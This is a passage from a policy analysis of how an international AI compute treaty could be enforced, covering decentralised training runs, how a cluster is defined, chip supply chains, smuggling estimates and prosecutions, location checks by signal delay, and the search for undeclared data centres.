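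Developers can also make each exchange smaller by rounding the numbers, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. The method behind Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, shrinks each exchange more than 146-fold. That would cut the 2 terabytes in the example to about 14 gigabytes, and the 11 minutes to four or five seconds.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer variant that removes some of the waiting by letting groups of chips train at their own pace while a central program merges their results as they come in. The resulting models did about as well as conventionally trained ones, even when the researchers deliberately made hardware fail. A major reason large companies study these methods is that they tolerate faulty or older hardware, so a treaty that restricted the research would also restrict ordinary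 engineering.

### Large companies with linked data centres

The governance paper *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that split a training run among their own clusters from communities that train over the internet without central control. These two cases raise different problems for a treaty.

Companies already split training across data centres on a modest scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Microsoft plans a network for training across distant regions. The main motive is electricity, because a utility that can't supply 5 or 10 gigawatts at one site may be able to supply a few hundred megawatts at each of many sites.

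Epoch AI analysed an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 American sites and joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of private fibre. The run would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4. It would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would exchange full updates at every step. Each exchange would take about a quarter of a second, and together they would lengthen the run by at most 5%, even without DiLoCo. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

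Companies still have reasons to prefer training on one campus. Each long link can fail, each site needs its own permits, and a future training method might need more communication than the fibre can carry. Epoch AI expects developers to build the biggest single sites they can and to link sites only when they can't get enough power at one.

Training split across several sites would evade a rule that assessed each building separately, but even the smallest site in the example draws 300 megawatts and holds about 110,000 chips. An inspector who can find Colossus 2 has a good chance of finding that site too, but would also have to learn that the sites were working together.

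### Groups of volunteers and small providers

Runs over the open internet use far less hardware. The table lists the largest public runs with known details, plus Pluralis-8B, which is smaller but used mostly consumer graphics cards. The FLOP figures assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Sites and chips | Leading run of the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
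| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s | Llama 3.1 405B, 630 times larger |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Not given | Grok 4, 1,700 times larger |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 sites at once, at least 8 B200s each | Grok 4, 1,050 times larger |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors | Grok 4, 19,000 times larger |

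The last column uses Grok 4 because no public estimate for a later run is higher.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest run of this kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a cryptocurrency network rewarded useful work. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with about 17 in an average round. Their chips computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for INTELLECT-1, a model a seventh of the size, was 82%.

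Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did slightly worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differ in training text and methods, so the scores don't isolate the effect of slow links.

Pluralis-8B was trained differently, using *Agora* (2026), a system in which each machine holds only part of the model, so contributors don't need expensive chips with a lot of memory. Over the 40-day run, all 330 contributors together averaged the speed of about 19 H100s at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need well over half a million such contributors.

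Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. Much of the work is having the model attempt tasks, which machines can do separately, using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Epoch AI reports that the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines making the attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. MIRI's limit on post-training may therefore be harder to enforce than its limit on new models.

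### Whether this defeats a threshold

Ball, who opposes most uses of compute thresholds, thinks decentralised training could make them fail. He argues in Hyperdimensional that some proposed rules would make data centres identify only customers who rent enough computing to train a regulated model. Such a threshold fails if one run can draw on several providers and none of them sees the total. When he wrote, he did not know whether a run could span data centres with different owners, or different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B has since been trained across different owners' data centres, and Agora was built to train across different kinds of chips, though only at small scale.

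The trend also supports his view. Decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the largest runs overall. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that, at those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. If Covenant-72B's successors kept to the trend, the largest decentralised run would reach about 10^25 FLOP in March 2027.

But Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to keep this up. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, was the largest of its kind and at its peak speed could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's participants own equipment worth around $30 billion, and the same amount of money would buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI uses these two cases to estimate that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and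 thinks they probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

The opposing argument is that spreading out a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Marin 535B-A23B, an open research model, began conventional training in August 2026. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens over about three months. The run uses 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems and should take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP (Huxiu, *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*, 2026), or around 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP per chip. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet at an average of 17 sites with eight chips each, used about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP per chip, and its settings imply a run of about 80 days. The internet run therefore needed about as many chips for its size as the conventional one, though the match is partly luck because the models have different designs and some Covenant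 sites had extra chips.

Decentralisation can increase the number of chips a developer needs. A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at one site. Given the efficiency loss Epoch AI calculates, a developer using DiLoCo across eight sites would need about 48,000 to get an equally good model. A register that tracks chips from the factory would show all of them, including those in buildings too small to attract an inspector. It would help less with consumer graphics cards, which millions of people own, but judging by Pluralis-8B, training a large model on them is very slow.

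Which argument matters more depends on the threshold. Covenant-72B used less than half a percent of 10^26 FLOP, so internet training runs pose little risk to a treaty with a threshold that high for now. MIRI's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, and Covenant-72B reached almost half of that with about 140 chips in an average round. Internet runs could therefore undermine a treaty with a ceiling that low, even if they use far less compute than Grok 4 did.

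Volunteer projects have to recruit strangers, which helps inspectors. Covenant-72B, for example, ran on a public network, and its developers published the model. A government with several modest data centres could use similar methods without recruiting anyone, and would probably have more chips than the volunteers.

### How a treaty could define a cluster

A rule about clusters has to define when separate chips count as one cluster. The American order of 2023 required reports on single data centres with links of 100 gigabits a second and a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, as Fenwick explains. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s. Two smaller sites joined by private fibre would not have counted, however closely they worked together. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, kept the numbers but dropped the requirement for a single site. The November rule on rented chips is similar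 in that it treats sites that share work as one data centre.

MIRI's draft, in its earlier version, is broader. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second.
- Someone has networked them to work together.

Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s then falls under the treaty's rules. Each Covenant-72B site would have exceeded that limit by itself, because eight B200s have the capacity of about 18 H100s. INTELLECT-1 is a better test because each of its sites had eight H100s, half the limit. Under the third condition, the sites count as one cluster, with seven times the limit.

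The bandwidth condition would often miss such runs. Lidin and colleagues measured their exchange times with each site capped at 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Twenty such connections total about 12 gigabits a second. MIRI could lower its limit, but a limit low enough to cover these connections would also cover ordinary internet service, and better compression would soon require an even lower one.

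The third condition therefore matters most. An inspector can check bandwidth by looking at cables and network equipment, but can't tell whether chips worked on the same model without knowing what they were doing. A run like Pluralis-8B adds a legal difficulty, because no participant ever holds the complete model. A treaty that imposes duties on "the developer" would have to define the term as the people who wrote the software, those who coordinated the run, or everyone who lent a machine.

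## Whether new chips can be tracked from factory to data centre

One way to catch a training run spread over many small sites is to register each AI chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. Registration looks manageable because only a handful of companies can make these chips. The record of US export controls suggests that tracking chips after they are sold would be much harder.

### The making of an AI chip

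Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factories. TSMC makes the H100 for Nvidia in Taiwan, building up the circuits in layers on silicon discs called wafers. A lithography machine projects each layer's pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it.

TSMC then cuts the wafer into separate processors, or dies. A die alone can't fetch data fast enough to be much use for AI, so TSMC mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from another supplier. This step is called advanced packaging. Server builders install the packaged chips, often eight to a machine, and sell the machines directly or through distributors.

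Koopmanschap and Barten survey who controls the manufacturing stages. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, trace the sales channels. The table combines their findings and adds what an inspector could count at each point.

| Stage | Who does it in 2026 | What an inspector could count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia and a few rivals | Nothing physical, but the design shows which chips to look for |
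| EUV lithography machines | ASML alone | Machines, which are huge and need regular servicing |
| Fabrication | TSMC, for almost all advanced processors | Wafers going in and working dies coming out |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Stacks delivered to each packaging plant |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC, with no alternative of similar scale or yield | Finished chips |
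| Server assembly | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE and others | Chips in each server |
| Sale | A few major distributors and many small resellers | Transfers, if every seller reports them |

A register would best start at packaging, when a usable AI chip first exists. Each advanced chip already contains a unique cryptographic key, which is harder to copy than a serial number on a sticker.

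Counting only wafers could leave large errors. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a standard wafer. The 32,000 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would come from about 530 wafers if every die worked, or about 1,070 if half failed. The 325 chips needed to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the same time would come from about a dozen wafers at most, few enough for a factory to hide by overstating its failure rate. Inspectors could also count memory stacks, because each H100 has five working ones. The 32,000 chips would need 160,000 stacks, and the memory makers' sales records should match the packaging plant's output.

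Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would work today, provided that states halted production at any factory they couldn't monitor and by default refused transfers outside the system. If tracking failed, states could stop production altogether, because there are so few plants to close. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not trade secrets, sovereignty, or how the US and China would check each other's enforcement.

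MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, includes similar rules. Members could normally buy AI chips but could not count on being allowed to buy chipmaking equipment, and non-members could buy neither. The rules for equipment are stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. If smuggling proved impossible to stop, they would fall back on banning the production of any new AI chips, which would also deprive people of chips for harmless uses.

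### What China makes for itself

China has a second supply chain, which is much smaller and mostly closed to outsiders. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of the dies. Estimates of how many chips the two companies could produce vary enormously.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend dies a year if it used all of this capacity for them. Yet *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027.

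These figures can be reconciled. The first is what SMIC's machines could produce if nothing else limited output. But SMIC also makes phone processors on its advanced lines, and a die needs memory before it can become an AI chip. Huawei's share can also shrink while its output grows, because Nvidia is expanding so fast.

Memory may limit Huawei more than the dies do. According to the same study, Chinese companies were already making HBM2 and had announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026. Nvidia used HBM3 in the H100 in 2022. Nvidia's H200 is only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, by the study's assessment. China's disadvantage against the H200 is therefore mostly in the number of chips, though Nvidia has since released much faster ones.

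China can't buy EUV lithography machines, so SMIC makes its advanced chips with older deep-ultraviolet machines, which have to expose some layers several times. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of ASML's best deep-ultraviolet machines to China. The machines already in China would keep working, so the ban would slow the growth of Chinese production more than it would reduce current output. SemiAnalysis says Huawei is also building its own factories, and that export controls don't cover all of them.

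An earlier SemiAnalysis report describes how Huawei also obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through intermediaries, including the chip designer Sophgo, because TSMC checked its end customers poorly. A thousand wafers can hold about 60,000 large processors. Wafers were diverted even at the most concentrated stage of production, so a treaty inspector at TSMC would have to find out who was behind each order as well as count the wafers. The US rule of November 2026 restored restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from ordering AI chips at TSMC and Samsung.

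ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for almost 90 simultaneous copies of the 10^26 run.

### A treaty with China and one without it

If China stayed out, the other parties could still monitor TSMC, ASML and the three big memory makers. They could refuse to supply China and require members such as Malaysia or Singapore to stop resale. This would be an export control regime with more countries enforcing it. It could slow China down, but it couldn't keep Chinese training runs below any of the proposed ceilings. A 90-day run at the highest ceiling, 10^27 FLOP, needs about 320,000 H100-equivalents, little more than a tenth of ChinaTalk's total.

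If China joined, inspectors would need access to SMIC, Huawei and the Chinese memory makers. SMIC's lines also produce phone processors, so inspectors counting wafers would have to separate those used for AI chips from those used for phones. Tracking HBM would help here too, since phones don't use it. But the inspectors would also learn how many of SMIC's chips work and perhaps how it obtained restricted equipment, which the US would want to know for its export controls. China would probably want those controls relaxed, or at least a promise that nobody would use the findings to tighten them.

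China would also want to verify production at TSMC, most of which takes place in Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, so deciding who inspects the factories, and under whose authority, could be harder than counting the chips.

### How many chips reach China illegally

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that these controls govern sales but don't verify where the chips end up. Estimates of smuggling therefore start from incomplete evidence, such as court cases, press reports and trade records.

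The think tank CNAS (2025) built a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known smuggling cases. Epoch AI made two estimates. It based the first on allegations from 2024 and 2025, adjusted for false or exaggerated reports and for undetected cases. It based the second, an estimate of the size of the black market, on reports of the number of sellers and their typical deals. The two results overlap substantially, but the second borrows from an earlier CNAS estimate, so it isn't fully independent of it. The software company SoftwareSeni quotes the resulting range.

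*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can arise without smuggling, since one country may record where goods were made and the other where they were going next. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) instead measures restricted Nvidia chips in China by the power they draw.

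| Source | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, allegations only | To the end of 2025 | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI's full estimate, quoted by SoftwareSeni | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median about 660,000 |
| Juniewicz | 2024 and 2025 | Over $3 billion of servers through Malaysia alone |
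| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips |

At a kilowatt per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.5 million H100s. That is close to the top of Epoch AI's range, though the 1.5-gigawatt figure covers almost a year more. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100s would be about 3% of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world at the end of 2025, ignoring differences between chip models. That many H100s could carry out 20 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, even though 3% sounds low for a system with no tracking.

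### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

Smugglers mostly use ordinary trade routes and false paperwork. *5G CATS* recounts that in August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people in California with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers by the same route. In both cases, investigators reconstructed what had happened from shipping and payment records months or years later.

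The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro, one of the main server builders. An indictment in March 2026 accuses three men linked to the company, including an executive, of conspiring to smuggle servers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged conspirators prepared for an inspection by filling a site with non-working replicas that carried the makers' labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Grunewald (2026) notes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that a single firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers. Those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity, so someone could have spotted the problem from the order alone.

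*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It identifies university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia as likely routes for chips, and examines the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of them.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, spent the same amount. Grunewald reports that it imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many chips were in those warehouses.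 Megaspeed denies smuggling.

McGuire adds details about Megaspeed that should have prompted questions much earlier. The company became an official Nvidia cloud partner four days after a change of ownership made it Singaporean on paper. It had no customers at the time, and it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list, but other companies kept supplying it with Nvidia chips, so one seller's blacklist is not a substitute for a shared register.

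### Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the statement as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

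In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He also writes that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had opened the hearing by asking whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

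Huang's admission confirms that chips are smuggled, which few specialists doubted, but doesn't show how many. McGuire says senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and got only evasive answers. Huang's company, which makes most of the world's AI chips, either doesn't know where all of them are or won't disclose it.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could help to report its own location. In the method that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge. The chip uses its secret key to produce a reply that no other chip could give, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

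**maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed**

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives:

**0.005 seconds × 200,000 km per second = 1,000 km**

The real distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further.

How useful this is depends on geography. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server in less than 26 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was not in Shenzhen. But a chip in southern Yunnan, in China, could answer a Bangkok server within 10 milliseconds, so inspectors in Bangkok would need a faster reply or a server further south.

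A cheat can easily add delay, but this only makes the chip look further away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private links could also make a chip look closer than it is. This works only if the inspector estimates distance from typical internet speeds, because no link can be faster than light in a vacuum. An inspector who used the speed of light would get a less precise limit of 1,500 kilometres for the same 10 milliseconds. A cheat would then have to take over a landmark server, or extract the chip's key and use it in a device at the approved site while the chip worked elsewhere.

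Key extraction is a serious worry if the cheater is a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the H100's protection against reinstalling older, flawed firmware is probably not secure enough, and that reliable checks might therefore need new chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes better physical protection for the key. Its design could also let a chip prove that it is "in an allowable area" without revealing where, which might matter to a state that doesn't want its rival to know where its data centres are.

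Trials so far are small. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a rented chip using public measurement servers. The timings were consistent with the chip's true location and ruled out 9 of 11 false ones around the world. One of the 169 servers that responded had the wrong listed location and so gave a physically impossible result, which the method discarded after checking it against the others. A treaty would need a lower miss rate, but a treaty body could place its own measurement servers near the borders that matter most.

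The cost would be low. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. With 20 million chips, even the higher annual estimate is only about 60 cents per chip.

### Chips that do not answer

Signal delay can locate a chip only when it is running and connected. Chips that are broken or stored in a crate or warehouse can't reply, so a missing reply doesn't prove smuggling. Megaspeed's warehouses show how long it can remain unclear whether chips have been smuggled.

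As a simple supplement, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an authority pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or other office. Data centres already replace about 0.45% of these chips each year because of faults, so removing a few more would not disrupt them much.

Small samples would be enough to detect large diversions:

**chance of detection = 1 − (share of chips still in place)^(number requested)**

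Suppose an owner had 136,000 chips and sent 50,000 abroad. About 63% would still be in place, so a request for ten random chips would include at least one missing chip 99% of the time. If only 1% were missing, the authority would have to request about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of including a missing one. The owner might also send a replica with a copied label in place of a missing chip, so staff would need to power up each chip and check its key.

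### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced its own location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as an option for customers. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export control agency. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far, which is about 0.5% of all AI chips and fewer than Megaspeed bought. The new requirement doesn't mention universities or other companies that buy chips for their own use, and a smuggler has no reason to run the software.

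The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would legally require some form of checking. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department could choose signal delay or only periodic inspections. Rehman objects that a year is too long and that owners could move evidence before a predictable inspection.

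The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. The November announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for detecting careless smugglers, but the association is right that nobody has tested whether tracking can withstand a determined government.

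*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a reseller with a base in Malaysia who worries that the latest export rules will slow down honest customers and end up "vilifying an entire region".

The bill's prospects have improved quickly. Scott backed it and related measures on the day of the hearing (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December, negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the Act (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Both chambers still have to vote. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, because location checks can show that a chip is missing but don't stop anyone from using it.

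### From export controls to a treaty

The smuggling recorded so far took place under a system in which almost nobody outside the US had a duty to help prevent it. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the buyer plans to divert the chips. BIS has no central register of chip owners and, according to Avellar and Grunewald, works with a small budget and outdated technology. Chinese customs officers have no reason to stop a shipment that their government wants.

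A treaty could require sellers to register every transfer, owners to produce their chips on request, and Chinese officials to seize unregistered ones. Buyers would also have more reason to cooperate if tracking got them access to chips. The reseller who complained about the new rules says his company will gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helps customers get approval. Today's leakage from private smuggling is therefore probably close to the worst case under a treaty.

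This evidence is less useful for judging how a government that has signed might cheat. A state can give false papers to its own customs service, delay inspectors and assign skilled engineers to extract keys from the chips. If it controlled the factory, it could also divert chips before anyone registered them. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s because they concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared. Nuclear inspectors later began using wider information about each country, and chip inspectors would have to do the same.

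How much leakage a treaty can tolerate depends on its ceiling. Suppose factories make 10 million H100-equivalents a year, and a cheat wants to reach the ceiling in 90 days with diverted chips:

| Ceiling | Chips needed | Share of a year's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.003% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 0.03% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 0.3% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 3% |

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have taken about 3% of the world's AI chips to China. If a treaty set a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, tracking would only have to work somewhat better than export controls have, particularly because diverted chips usually end up with many different owners. Under MIRI's lower ceiling, one developer could violate the treaty by obtaining one in every 30,000 chips through diversion. A register of ordinary commercial goods is unlikely to be that accurate, so a treaty with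 such a low limit would need other ways to find small clusters.

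## Whether existing and undeclared data centres can be found

A register of new chips would not cover the millions that companies already own. When a treaty took effect, each state would declare its data centres, and the others would want to check that it had declared them all. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared data centres is the part of enforcement most likely to fail.

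### Three enforcement problems

They start from the principle that wherever anyone has enough computing power to break a treaty, inspectors must be monitoring it. Enforcement then involves three problems:

- stopping owners from misusing chips that inspectors already monitor
- getting every new chip into a monitored site
- finding existing chips that are somewhere else

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how each problem changes as dangerous models need less computation and the treaty's limit has to fall. Inspectors check known chips individually, so a lower limit means more chips to check, but the method still works. If inspectors can't tell what the chips in a building are doing, they can have its power cut off. New chips come from a few factories, which states could close in the worst case. Hidden chips are a harder problem because a smaller data centre looks more like an ordinary building, and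 there are many more ordinary buildings of that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found that the proposals paid less attention to finding hidden chips than to monitoring known ones. Two of them, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include no method of finding hidden sites. The omission matters less in Aguirre's proposal, because its ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is a hundred times higher than the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

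If states could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden data centres only once, when the treaty began, because no new chips could reach a hidden site. But the record of export controls suggests that some chips would escape tracking. With a ceiling as low as MIRI's, even a small number of untracked chips could matter, so tracking might fail almost as early as the search, and inspectors would have to keep searching.

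### Chips with a known owner

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of 20.2 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to specific companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and the remaining 3.36 million to all other buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as numbers of chips, but Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents.

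According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone held about a quarter (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). A treaty body could therefore learn about most of the world's AI chips from these five companies' records.

Chips with no identified owner aren't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership estimates each large customer's share of Nvidia's sales from earnings statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending, rather than tracking individual chips. Microsoft's share of data centre revenue, for example, is estimated at about 21%. The rest falls under "Other", which consists largely of buyers that nobody has estimated separately. In Epoch AI's charts, this category even includes some owners with reliable estimates, such as Tesla. Some chips may not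 have reached a data centre yet, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts most of them when the maker delivers them to its immediate customer, which may be a server builder. Installation can take weeks or months more.

A chip can also be hidden when its owner is known. Epoch AI's figures show who owns chips, not where they are or what they are used for, so a company known to own a million chips could still keep 10,000 of them in an undeclared building. Epoch AI also leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. It probably counts most of them under "Other", because the official buyer was usually a small company outside China. If it counts all of them there, the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would make up about a fifth of the 3.36 million in that category.

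Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million and leave about a million without a known owner. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which is above every ceiling in the treaty proposals. But in one place they would also draw more than a gigawatt, about as much as Colossus 2, and would be extremely hard to hide.

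### Chips with a known location

Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI had located sites with about 15% of the world's AI chips. That figure, from the launch of Epoch AI's catalogue in late 2025, is out of date. At the launch, 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Coverage rose to 26% in March 2026 and to 44%, across 86 sites, in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The catalogue's *Methodology* estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

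The unlocated part isn't necessarily hidden either, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Its researchers usually start with a news report, company announcement or social media post. For example, a *New York Times* article alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

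Any such catalogue also goes out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips, equal to a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025.

### How analysts recognise a data centre

Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by a combination of three features: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment also indicates the site's size. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, almost exactly the amount in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they once mistook another kind of cooling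 unit for cooling towers and estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

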